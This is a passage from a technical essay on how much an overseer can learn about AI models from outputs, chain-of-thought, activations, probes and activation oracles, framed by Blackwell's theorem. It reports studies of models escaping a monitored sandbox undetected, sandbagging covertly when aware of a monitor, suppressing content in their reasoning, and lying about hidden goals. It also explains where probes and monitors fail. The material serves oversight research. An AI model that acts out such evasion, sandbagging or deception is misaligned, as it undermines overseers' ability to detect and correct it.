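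The institute also told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can do. The monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it made an attempt, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it refused in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs in the weakest one. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Actions alone have become a weaker signal in this setting, but we can't tell from these results how much the reasoning would have added, because no monitor read it.

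Blackwell's theorem compares fixed tables of probabilities, but the signal can also change when the model is aware that someone is reading it. Mahran cites an experiment by Li and colleagues, who prompted models to underperform on purpose while a monitor read their reasoning and answers. Among the attempts that lowered the score, the monitor approved 2–6% when the models were unaware of it and 16–36% when they were aware. An overseer who had measured the monitor's error rates on unaware models would have trusted it too much. The monitor still caught most of the covert attempts, and trying to be covert made it harder for most models to underperform. The reasoning and the answer come from the same computation, so changing one can disturb the other.

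OpenAI also expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) tracked two rough indicators, which were how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what the reasoning contains. Models could do more without written reasoning as they got better at predicting text in the first stage of training, and with some changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had described the lack of control as reassuring. UK AISI has since found that newer models are better at leaving out specified content when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over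 tens of thousands of words.

How well a model can control its reasoning does not reliably show how much a monitor can learn from that reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two in 12 models and found that the relationship varied with the kind of control and with what the monitor had to predict. A model might be able to leave a word out of its reasoning on request, even though the reasoning still contains everything the overseer needs.

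The decline may also be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports on an added training stage that rewards reasoning for having high mutual information with the model's own output, and that needs neither labelled examples nor a monitor. The training improved monitoring in all three models tested whose reasoning had become less informative, for example because earlier training had compressed it. In other models, whose reasoning had not deteriorated, it helped monitors and probes predict unsafe responses. Since higher mutual information doesn't guarantee better decisions, the improvement in predicting unsafe responses is the stronger evidence that the training helps an overseer.

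## Can an overseer use information that is present but hard to read?

Blackwell's theorem describes an ideal overseer, who can carry out any calculation, knows how likely each reading is in each state, and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. A real overseer may have a model's activations but be unable to compute the answer from them, may not know what the readings mean, or may draw the wrong conclusion. In any of these cases, the signal that ranks lower in Blackwell's order can be more useful.

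### An internal state that a linear probe can't read

Suppose *S* is 1 if an agent will cheat and 0 if it won't, with equal probability. The agent's internal state consists of two numbers. *A* is the result of a coin toss that has nothing to do with cheating. *B* is *A* xor *S*, which means that *B* is 1 if *A* and *S* differ and 0 if they are the same. The four possible cases are equally likely:

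| *A* | *B* | *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (honest) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 (honest) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 (cheats) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 (cheats) |

An overseer who reads only *A* or only *B* is right 50% of the time, because the agent cheats half of the time whatever value that number has.

A linear probe flags the agent when *w*<sub>1</sub>*A* + *w*<sub>2</sub>*B* + *b* is positive. A probe that flags the agent whenever *A* + *B* is at least 1 is right in three of the four cases, or 75% of the time. No linear probe does better, because none can get all four cases right. To flag both cheating cases, *w*<sub>1</sub> + *b* and *w*<sub>2</sub> + *b* must both be positive, so their sum, *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + 2*b*, must be positive. To pass both honest cases, *b* and *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + *b* must both be zero or less, so that same sum must be zero or less. An overseer who computes the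 xor, for example as |*A* − *B*|, is right every time.

The best linear probes for this state are the sensitive and specific tests from earlier sections. Flagging when *A* + *B* is at least 1 catches every cheat but also flags half of the honest agents, while flagging only when *A* is 1 and *B* is 0 catches half of the cheats and flags no honest agents. In the deployment problem, where 20% of models are unsafe and deploying an unsafe one loses 3, an overseer using a linear probe can therefore earn at most 0.50, while one who computes the xor earns 0.80.

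If the agent truthfully reports *S*, the report is a garbling of the internal state, since anyone can compute it from *A* and *B*. The state is also a garbling of the report, because someone who knows *S* can toss a coin for *A* and work out *B*. An ideal overseer is therefore indifferent between them, but the linear reader earns 0.80 with the report and 0.50 with the state. If the report were wrong a tenth of the time, it would have the same error rates as H, and the internal state would have a strict advantage over it. The linear reader would still prefer the report, earning 0.66 with it.

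### Measuring what a limited reader can extract

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to the reader. They start with a predictive family *𝒱*, the set of rules the reader is able to use. Each rule *f* turns an observation *x* into probabilities *f*[*x*] for the possible answers, and the family must allow the reader to ignore the observation. The uncertainty about *Y* that remains after seeing *X* is the lowest average penalty the reader can achieve,

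*H*<sub>𝒱</sub>(*Y* | *X*) = min<sub>*f*∈𝒱</sub> E[−log *f*[*X*](*Y*)],

and the usable information is the reduction in uncertainty,

*I*<sub>𝒱</sub>(*X* → *Y*) = *H*<sub>𝒱</sub>(*Y*) − *H*<sub>𝒱</sub>(*Y* | *X*),

where *H*<sub>𝒱</sub>(*Y*) is the lowest penalty without an observation. If the family contains every possible rule, usable information is the same as mutual information. For a certain family of linear predictions, it is proportional to *R*², the share of variance explained, which many probing studies report.

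Processing can increase usable information. An intercepted message in code may have high mutual information with an enemy's plans, and decrypting the message can't increase it. But someone who can't break codes gets almost no usable information from the message until somebody decrypts it. This doesn't contradict Blackwell, because an ideal reader could have decrypted the message themselves.

The measure also depends on how we score the reader. Engineers often fit probes by logistic regression, which turns the linear score into a probability and minimises the same logarithmic penalty. In the xor example, neither *A* nor *B* is correlated with *S*, so the best fit gives both a coefficient of zero and always predicts 50%. The usable information is then zero bits, although a linear threshold can be right 75% of the time. An evaluator who fitted this probe might wrongly conclude that the agent's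 internal state contains no information about cheating.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, replace the logarithmic penalty with any payoff *u*. If the reader already has *X*, the usable information in an extra signal *Z* is

max<sub>*d*∈𝒱</sub> E[*u*(*Y*, *d*(*X*, *Z*))] − max<sub>*d*∈𝒱</sub> E[*u*(*Y*, *d*(*X*))].

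When the reader can use every rule *d*, this is the gain in value from the earlier sections. If the payoff is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, the internal state in the xor example is worth 0.25 to a linear reader and 0.50 to an ideal one.

### When activations only seem to know more

Several studies have reported that AI models that generate video "know more than they show", because probes predict physical properties better from the models' activations than from their inputs or outputs. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, set out to find the same thing in models that generate human movement from a text description. These models start from random noise and remove it in steps. At each step, they estimate the finished movement from the activations, the noisy input and, in one model, the text. The estimate therefore can't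 contain anything about the finished movement that those sources lack, and if a probe does better on the activations than on the estimate, the information may only be easier to extract there.

Ghorbani recorded every layer of three models over 9,000 generated movements. When Ghorbani tuned the methods for reading the estimate as carefully as the probes, adding a layer's activations to the estimate improved the score by at most 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A control showed that the experiment could detect a gain of that size. With the usual methods, the activations had seemed to predict balance and flight better than the estimate did. The one larger gain was in predicting how fast a jumping body falls. Early in the process, the activations of two of the models added about 0.08 to that score, and the gain faded as the estimate improved.

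Ghorbani also found a counterpart to the xor example in a real video model, Wan 2.1. Other researchers had found that a linear probe on the model's compressed representation of a video distinguished plausible from implausible physics no better than chance. Ghorbani applied one fixed operation to that representation, computing the size of the changes between neighbouring frames. A linear probe on the result then identified the plausible video in 78% of pairs. In the xor example, taking the absolute difference |*A* − *B*| likewise makes the answer readable by a linear probe.

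### What survives limited computation

The imitation argument in Blackwell's theorem still works for an overseer who can carry out the garbling. For a language model's output, the garbling consists of the remaining layers and the random draw of a token. An insider with the weights can run these steps with no more computation than the model normally uses, and so can always do at least as well as someone who sees only the output. An insider who has a recording of a middle layer but not the weights may be unable to run them, and could find the output alone more useful.

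Adding a signal is also safer than replacing one, because even a limited reader can ignore the activations and use the output. An evaluator who has to choose between the two can't rely on this argument, and may get nothing from a strict advantage that takes too much computation to use. (Differences in computational cost also provide one way to define privileged access.)

### Not knowing what a reading means

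The overseer in the deployment example knows that H fires for 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, but nobody knows the corresponding rates for raw activations. *Informativeness orders over ambiguous experiments* (Zichang Wang, 2022) extends Blackwell's order to signals whose probabilities the decision maker doesn't know.

One of Wang's examples compares a perfect signal in an unknown code with a signal that is right 90% of the time and has a known meaning. For an overseer, the perfect signal could be a light that comes on either for exactly the unsafe models or for exactly the safe ones. Under either code, the light is strictly more informative than H. But an overseer who considers the two codes equally likely learns nothing from it, so in the deployment problem it is worth 0.20, the same as no signal, compared with 0.66 for H. The light is worth 0.52 to an overseer who is 80% sure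 of the code. H is the better signal if the overseer is less than 90% sure.

One model that the overseer knows to be unsafe would settle which code the light uses. Activations have many more possible codes. Suppose an overseer records 4,096 numbers, each 0 or 1, and *S* is the xor of two of them, while the rest are unrelated coin tosses. There are about 8.4 million possible pairs. Each labelled case rules out about half of the remaining wrong pairs, so after 30 cases the chance that any wrong pair is left is below 1%. This works only because the overseer knows to look for the xor of two numbers. An overseer who considers every possible rule learns nothing from those 30 cases about combinations of numbers that didn't appear in them. Considering only some rules can cause an overseer to miss information, but it also lets the overseer learn from a limited number of examples.

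Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error in estimating usable information from labelled cases. The limit typically shrinks with the square root of the number of cases and grows with the complexity of the predictive family. For a yes-or-no question and a reader whose probabilities always lie between 1% and 99%, 1,000 cases guarantee an estimate only to within about 1.1 bits with 95% confidence, even if we leave out the part of the limit that depends on the family. The usable information itself is at most 1 bit. With 100,000 cases, the limit falls to 0.11 bits. Actual errors may be much smaller, but too few cases can still mislead. Ghorbani's pilot study, with 256 movements, had pointed to the opposite conclusion from the full study.

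The guarantee also requires labelled cases from the population the overseer cares about. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) found that probe scores in one set of models fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on a different kind of data, mostly because the new data contained less of the relevant information. An overseer who didn't know this might blame the drop on the model's representation.

Labels for cheating often come from outputs, which limits what a probe can learn. Suppose outputs reveal a random half of all cheats. The undetected cheats then have the same kinds of internal states as the detected ones, so a probe trained on the detected cases can flag both. Now suppose some agents cheat openly and others covertly, with different internal states, and outputs reveal only the open cheats. Every covert cheat is then labeled honest in the training data. Even with unlimited data of this kind, the probe learns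 to classify covert cheats as honest with complete confidence, although their internal states distinguish them from honest behavior. It catches the same cheats as an outside observer and misses the covert ones, for which the overseer most needed internal access.

### What survives unknown probabilities

An overseer can sometimes rank two signals without knowing their error rates. In another of Wang's examples, two hospitals use the same COVID-19 test, and patients know only that its false positive and false negative rates are between 0 and 2%. One hospital has less experienced staff, so both of its error rates are 1.01 times the other's. Whatever the true rates are, the test at the hospital with more experienced staff is at least as good for every patient and every decision.

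Wang proves that one signal is at least as good as another for every decision maker if and only if, for every belief about the unknown probabilities, it ranks at least as high when each signal's table is averaged over that belief. Ranking higher under each possible table separately isn't enough, as the light with two codes shows. A sufficient condition is that one fixed garbling turns the stronger signal into the weaker one whatever the unknown probabilities are.

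A model's full internal states and its output meet this last condition, because the model randomly draws each token in the same way however the internal states relate to safety. An overseer who doesn't know what any activation means can still draw an output from the internal states and act on it as an outside observer would. The internal states are therefore at least as good as the output, but the overseer can't do better with them until they learn something about what the activations mean. Wang assumes that decision makers stick to the plan they made before seeing the signal, because people who face unknown probabilities may otherwise make inconsistent choices.

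It is a less serious problem if the overseer doesn't know how common unsafe models are. In *Prior-Free Blackwell*, the decision maker knows the signal's table and observes how often each reading occurs across the population, then chooses the action with the best worst case. Under those conditions, a signal that ranks higher in Blackwell's order is still never worse.

### Overseers who react too much or too little

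Even an overseer with the right table may give the evidence too much or too little weight. Suppose the probability of "unsafe" starts at 20%, and a signal should raise it to 24% four-fifths of the time and lower it to 4% otherwise. In the deployment problem, the overseer should deploy below 25%, so they should deploy after either reading, for an average payoff of 0.20. An overseer who overreacts, raising the probability to 28% instead of 24%, will block the model four-fifths of the time and get an average payoff of only 0.17, which is less than the 0.20 they would get with no signal.

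Underreaction is harmful in a different way. Suppose an overseer always updates only halfway from the prior to the correct belief. The next table compares a coarse signal with a finer one that splits the coarse signal's 35% reading into two readings.

| Signal | Correct belief | Probability | Overseer's belief | Action | Contribution to payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 5% | 0.50 | 12.5% | Deploy | 0.40 |
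| Coarse | 35% | 0.50 | 27.5% | Block | 0 |
| Fine | 5% | 0.50 | 12.5% | Deploy | 0.40 |
| Fine | 28% | 0.25 | 24% | Deploy | −0.03 |
| Fine | 42% | 0.25 | 31% | Block | 0 |

The overseer earns 0.40 with the coarse signal and 0.37 with the fine one, while a Bayesian would earn 0.40 with either. Both signals are still better than none. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a signal is always better than none for people who underreact, whereas people who overreact can lose without limit in some decision problems.

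Whitmeyer asks which updating rules guarantee that more information never hurts. The main result covers rules under which the overseer's belief depends only on the correct Bayesian belief, as in both examples above. Among these, Bayes' rule is the only one under which more information never lowers the payoff in any decision problem and always raises it in at least one.

The proof uses the payoff that the overseer's chosen action actually earns, plotted against the correct belief. For more information never to hurt, this curve must be convex in every decision problem, and a convex curve can jump only at its ends. Suppose the overseer distorts a correct belief *x* into a different belief *y*. Whitmeyer picks two actions that are equally good at *y* but not at *x*. If the overseer distorted beliefs very close to *x* into anything other than *y*, a tiny change in the evidence could switch the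 action and make the payoff jump. So the overseer must distort all beliefs near *x* into *y*. With three or more states, the same then holds for every belief that doesn't rule out a state, so the overseer learns nothing from evidence that leaves every state possible.

With only two states, some other rules satisfy the weaker requirement that more information never hurts. For example, an overseer could treat every probability below 5% as 5% and every probability above 95% as 95%, and update correctly in between. But suppose deploying an unsafe model lost 25. When H is silent, the probability of "unsafe" is 2.7%, which is below the threshold of 3.8%, so the overseer should deploy. The cautious overseer treats 2.7% as 5%, blocks the model and gets no benefit from H.

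Whitmeyer extends the result to some broader classes of rules, but some rules outside those classes are exceptions. In one, the overseer limits extreme beliefs less strictly when the signal as a whole is more informative. This rule isn't Bayesian, but under it more information never hurts and always helps in at least one decision.

An overseer may not notice the problem. Judging by their own beliefs, the underreacting overseer in the table expects a payoff of 0.25 with the coarse signal and 0.26 with the fine one, but the fine signal actually lowers their payoff by 0.03. Whitmeyer proves that overseers always value extra information by their own beliefs, and find some use for it, exactly when they distort beliefs by a fixed linear formula that keeps different beliefs distinct. Moving halfway from the prior is such a formula.

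Blackwell's guarantee still holds if overseers choose the right action for each reading in advance and follow that plan, because they don't have to rely on their own updating. For example, the underreacting overseer could decide to block at both 28% and 42%, and would earn 0.40 with the fine signal. Similarly, a company could fix a probe's cut-off before testing a model, instead of giving a committee more detailed readings and letting the members form an impression.

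## Do interpretability tools add to what outputs already show?

An overseer who can't interpret a model's internal states has to rely on a tool, such as a probe or a second model that describes activations in words. The tool's reading and the model's output are both computed from the internal states, so both are garblings of them. By Blackwell's theorem, the internal states are at least as useful as either one for any decision. The theorem doesn't rank the reading against the output, so the reading isn't guaranteed to be as useful as the output.

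Suppose a tool reports whether the internal alarm H has fired and is right 70% of the time. In the deployment problem, where 20% of models are unsafe and deploying an unsafe one loses 3, the tool is worth 0.32, compared with 0.20 for no signal, 0.43 for the output warning O, and 0.66 for H itself. An overseer who already has O gains nothing from the tool, because neither of its readings would change the decision. If the loss were 4, using the tool with O would be worth 0.03 more than using O alone.

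A tool's score alone doesn't show whether an overseer needs the tool. A fair test gives two overseers the model's inputs, outputs and explanations, gives only one of them the tool's reading, and compares their decisions.

### Explanations for an ideal reader and for people

Some explanations can never pass this test if the reader is ideal. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider explanations computed from the features of a case and a model's prediction about it, such as a heatmap of the words in a review that most influenced the prediction. A reader who has the features and the prediction can work out the explanation, and a reader who also has the explanation can ignore it. The information with the explanation and the information without it are therefore garblings of each other, so by Blackwell's theorem they have the same value in every decision problem.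 The prediction also adds nothing if the reader has everything the model had as input.

Guo and colleagues describe two ways an explanation can still help people, who are not ideal readers. Someone who takes in only a noisy version of the features may find the explanation easier to use. Someone who has the right beliefs but chooses badly may use it to judge whether to accept the prediction. An explanation can't help a person who doesn't know how features, predictions and the truth are related, unless it directly contains the answer.

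Guo and colleagues therefore propose measuring three quantities. The first is how much an ideal reader would gain from the features, which limits what any explanation can achieve. The second is how much of that gain people fail to get unaided. The third is how much better people actually do when they see the explanation. Because every text in a dataset of long texts is different, a naive calculation of the first quantity would credit the ideal reader with perfect knowledge. To avoid this, they group similar texts and check the result on texts they held back.

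They applied this to an earlier study in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Heatmaps of the influential words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and heatmaps of randomly chosen words raised it by 7. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than the content of the explanation. In a study where people judged whether product reviews were positive, explanations changed accuracy by −2 to +1 points. Unaided readers in that study had already used nearly all the information in the explanations.

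The proposition has an important exception for oversight, because it assumes that the rule for computing the explanation doesn't depend on the state of interest. If the overseer wants to know which of two models produced a text, a reading of the activations depends on which model it was, so it can give even an ideal reader new information. Guo and colleagues ran an audit of this kind to find out whether a model's training data had included toxic comments. They used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a small number of active "features" that a language model then labels. An ideal reader could get nearly all the available value from the top three features, but a language model standing in for a human auditor gained only 2 points of accuracy from those three, and 4 points from five.

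### Predicting models with hidden rules

*Pando*, the benchmark behind the accuracy bound described earlier, is the most carefully controlled version of the fair test. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model sees ten labelled fields describing a car, such as its colour and horsepower, and decides whether to buy it. The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. The rule is in the model's weights, so an auditor can't find it by reading the prompt.

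A third of the models learned to give the true reasons for each decision, and a third learned no explanations. The rest learned to give confident reasons based on fields that the real rule doesn't use.

The auditor is a language model that sees ten inputs and the hidden-rule model's decision on each. It may also see one interpretability tool's output on the same inputs. It writes down a rule, which a second language model uses to predict the hidden-rule model's decisions on 90 other inputs. A rival auditor gets no tool but sees how the hidden-rule model continues after the words "yes, because" or "no, because".

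The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. Each figure is an average over 240 models, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

| Auditor sees the ten decisions and | No explanations | True explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
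| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model's explanations are true, asking it for its reasons is the best method. When they are absent or misleading, the two gradient methods do best, improving on the decisions alone by roughly 3 to 5 points. A gradient measures how much a tiny change in each field would shift the model's preference between yes and no, and relevance patching refines the same idea. The logit lens, circuit tracing and the sparse autoencoder do not help reliably. The logit lens converts activations from the middle of the network into token probabilities, as if they came from the last layer, and circuit tracing follows how features influence one another through the layers.

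The gradient methods helped more with finding the right fields than with predicting decisions. When there were no explanations, relevance patching raised the auditor's score for naming the fields in the rule from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. To predict every decision, the auditor also needs to know the thresholds, such as the minimum horsepower.

To explain why the tools differed, Zhong and colleagues examined the importance scores that each one gave to five fields in 80 models. With relevance patching, whether a field was part of the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in scores, and which field it was accounted for 3%. With the logit lens, the figures were 2% and 47%. The logit lens therefore mostly picks up what the model represents, such as the colour of the car, whether or not the colour affects the decision, while gradients pick up how the model uses that information. This means a tool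 can read internal states accurately and still leave out the information an auditor needs.

An outsider could get information similar to a gradient's by changing one field at a time and querying the model again, so the advantage of using gradients is partly that it takes fewer queries. Consistent with this, *Pando* also found that relevance patching led by about 10 points when the auditor had only three decisions to work from, and that its lead shrank as the number of decisions grew.

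Part of it may also come from the auditor making poor use of the decisions. Zhong and colleagues ran a simple program that looks for decision trees consistent with the ten decisions and takes a vote among them. Without any internal access, it scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 in the three settings, about the same as the auditor with plain gradients. The program relies on the rule being a tree, which nobody would know about a real model. But its scores show that the ten decisions contained more information than the auditor extracted.

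For truthful models, auditors did better with the model's explanations than with tools, but no auditors had both, so the experiment did not test whether tools add anything to explanations. The models were also small and their rules artificial. Zhong and colleagues think this makes the weak results more worrying, because real audits are harder. They had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 improved auditors, and the best gained only 1 or 2 points over relevance patching.

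### Tools that answer in words

A verbalizer is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in ordinary language. It is more convenient than a probe because an overseer can ask it any question. But its answers may come from the large amount of information about the world it learned in training instead of from the activations.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using questions such as which currency a country uses. A verbalizer trained to answer questions about the activations of Llama 3.1 8B was right 64% of the time on average, and so was an ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the original text. With another model, Ministral, the text-only copy did better, by 68% to 61%. They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and answers based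 on the reconstruction were about as good as the verbalizer's on most of the tasks. So success on these questions may require nothing from the activations except the prompt, which the overseer already has.

In a harder test, Li and colleagues taught the target model facts about invented people with invented attributes, such as a favourite food that doesn't exist, which the verbalizer had never encountered. The verbalizer and an untrained alternative both scored zero on all six kinds of question. The researchers then reversed the roles, teaching facts about invented people to the verbalizer and not to the target. The target knew nothing about these people, so a faithful reading of its activations would have reported nothing about them. But the verbalizer gave the answers it had been taught 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Guessing among the possible answers would be right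 at least 10% of the time, and on most questions the verbalizer did much better than that.

In Blackwell's terms, the verbalizer's own knowledge is noise. It doesn't depend on what the target model knows, so it can't help an overseer find that out, although it makes the answers sound better informed.

Training on more varied data gives better results. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on about a million examples, including text classification and predicting the words before or after a stretch of activations. They then applied these "oracles" to models with secrets that did not appear in the prompt. In one test, the target model gives clues to a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads internal states. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles matched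 or beat the best earlier method of any kind, including black-box methods.

They also repeated the test with invented people, using their own version of the data and prompts that contained only a name. Accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% for open models, and reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. These scores are low, but the information wasn't in the text, so the oracles must have read some of it from the activations.

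The oracles are often wrong, and it is hard to tell when. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles and found that none gave a useful signal when asked to state its confidence as a number. Scoring each answer on a list of candidates worked much better, but the auditor must be able to list the possible secrets in advance. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training in four ways to reduce vague and made-up answers. The changes made the oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

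### Planted behaviours and natural ones

Nearly all of these tests use models that researchers have trained to have a secret or a quirk. Such training may leave unusually clear traces. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, instead studied odd behaviour that no one had deliberately trained into the model. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

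Another language model, the predictor, read the original conversation and estimated whether a particular change to the prompt would change the target model's behaviour. In some runs it could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a free-form description of an activation. The researchers had found the right answers by making each change and sampling new replies. None of the tools improved the predictions compared with reading the conversation alone. This held for both target models and for predictors from three companies.

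The tools did change the predictor's answers, sometimes for the better, but misleading or missing information cancelled out the gains. The readings usually included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it produced, but hardly ever linked the two. Among the changes that did affect the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly identified the cause in only 0.6% of cases. As in *Pando*, the tools mostly showed what the model was representing, but the auditor needed to know what the model would do with it.

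Even with planted behaviours, the advantage depends on what the tool is compared with. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an investigating agent different tools for finding a model's hidden behaviour. On models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents, tools that read activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On another group of models, they made almost no difference. The best black-box tools, which help the investigator question the model in a structured way, did better than any of the tools that read activations.

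### Detecting deception

Deception seems like the strongest case for looking inside a model, because a good lie looks like an honest answer. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe on simple facts that a model stated when told to pretend to be honest or to pretend to be deceptive. They then tested whether the probe could detect deception in quite different situations, such as a model concealing insider trading.

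The probe's AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B were between 0.96 and 0.999, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). An AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive example higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But the researchers noted that the deception in those tests was visible in the transcript or the model's written reasoning, so someone reading the text might have done just as well.

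Later work therefore applied the fair test to probes by measuring a "black-to-white boost", which is how much better a text monitor does when it also sees the probe's scores. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that Parrack and colleagues made this comparison in 2025 and found that the probes often flagged harmless fiction and role-play as deceptive. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) traces such errors to other differences between the honest and deceptive training examples, and proposes simpler training data that removes those differences. It also describes an earlier probe whose makers had to choose its direction from experimental results, because it pointed the opposite way from what was expected. Without labelled examples, an overseer could have read that probe backwards, like the light in an unknown code from the previous section.

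Natarajan and colleagues tested how well probes transfer to new kinds of deception in Gemma 2 9B. Across ten datasets, the standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.69. On one of them, in which models under pressure contradict facts they have learned, it scored only 0.37, so it tended to rank lies below honest answers. The best single replacement probe raised the average to 0.72. Choosing a different probe for each dataset raised it to 0.80, but this figure is inflated because they chose each probe after seeing how it performed on that dataset. Probes trained on examples from the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations clearly contained something that separated lies from honest answers, although it could partly have been the style of the dataset.

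More data and larger probes have since reduced the problem. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. They trained probes on these transcripts and used them to monitor coding agents that had been told to carry out a hidden side task. After each action, the probe compares the activations for "yes" and "no" answers to a question such as whether the agent did anything the user hadn't asked for. On two sets of tasks, the best probes scored 98.7% and 98.0%, against 97.7% and 97.6% for the best text monitors that saw only the agent's actions.

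The probes also take far less compute to run, which may matter more than a lead of a point or less. The comparison isn't quite fair to the text monitors, because they didn't receive the agent's system prompt, whereas the activations depend on it. Some of the probes' lead may therefore come from this extra input. The experiment also didn't measure how much a monitor would gain from having both the text and the activations.

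A second experiment gives clearer evidence of a strict advantage. Hollinsworth and colleagues took two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. One is lying and the other is telling the truth, but their transcripts look the same once the reasoning is removed. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. If models that lie about this goal were the unsafe ones in the deployment problem, the probe would be worth 0.74, compared with 0.20 for the denial alone, which is the same as having no signal.

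With only two models, however, any consistent difference between them could produce a good score by luck. The probes also worked within a single model, which makes luck a less likely explanation. There they separated the goal the model really had from goals it didn't have, with AUROCs as high as 99.7%. Because the two models give their denials in the same conversation, the information the probe adds when comparing them must be about the weights, as shown earlier. An outsider who could ask the two models many other questions might still find a difference.

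By contrast, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* summarises an earlier comparison of lie detectors on seven kinds of lie, in which every detector did worst on the lies that the transcript could not reveal. An overseer most needs internal access for these lies. The success with hidden goals has so far come from models that researchers trained to have them.

### When a tool finds nothing

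Other researchers had tried probes in the hidden-goals setting and found them ineffective before Hollinsworth and colleagues succeeded there. An overseer who had taken that earlier failure as proof that the models contained no sign of lying would have been wrong.

Mahran proves the general point in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. If a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model's internal states for them must differ, because a fixed rule can't turn one state into two readings. Matching readings prove that the internal states are the same only if the probe never gives two different states the same reading.

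In the xor example, a probe that reads only *A* cannot distinguish an honest agent (*A* = 0, *B* = 0) from a cheat (*A* = 0, *B* = 1). Positive findings also need some care, because a probe that separates role-play from factual answers detects a real difference, but not the one between lying and honesty.

In practice, an overseer doesn't need proof of safety. Silence from an alarm that rarely misses, such as H, is good evidence. But the overseer has to know the miss rate, which can change when someone alters the tool.

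In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained models to play the secret-word game with one of five words, then trained activation oracles on those models' own activations. An oracle trained on a model often failed to name that model's secret word. Among models that gave helpful clues and had trained only on the game, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word in 94% of cases, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret.

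A linear probe could still identify the word from the oracle's own internal states far more often than chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the effects of training from a group of the oracle's middle layers, the oracle again gave the word a higher probability. The information had reached the oracle, but training had suppressed it in the oracle's answers. The study covered only one base model and five words, so it isn't clear how common such blind spots are.

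Suppose that the 20% of models that hide a certain word are unsafe, and that an oracle never names the word for a safe model. If the original oracle doesn't name the word, the probability that the model is unsafe falls to 1.5%. With the specialist oracle, it falls only to 14%. If deploying a safe model gains 1 and deploying an unsafe one loses 20, the overseer should deploy only when this probability is below 4.8%. An overseer who uses the specialist but assumes the original's miss rate will deploy whenever the specialist doesn't name the word, and will lose 1.8 on average, compared with 0 for blocking every model. To avoid this, the overseer has to measure the miss rate again after retraining a tool, using models whose hidden words are already known.

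## What can a model's report about itself add?

An overseer can also ask the model about itself, for example whether it cheated on a coding task it has just finished. The model computes its answer from its internal states, so the answer is a garbling of them, like any other output. Someone with full access to those states can therefore do at least as well as someone who has only the answer.

The argument covers only the internal states that produce the answer. If the overseer asks in a new conversation, the model computes its answer in a separate run, so the answer need not be a garbling of the internal states from the coding run. An insider who recorded only the coding run may therefore learn something by asking.

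An outside observer doesn't have access to the model's internal states, so the relevant question is what a self-report adds to the outputs they have already seen. By the strictness criterion, the report gives a strict advantage exactly when the state of interest still depends statistically on it, given those outputs.

### An honest report in the deployment example

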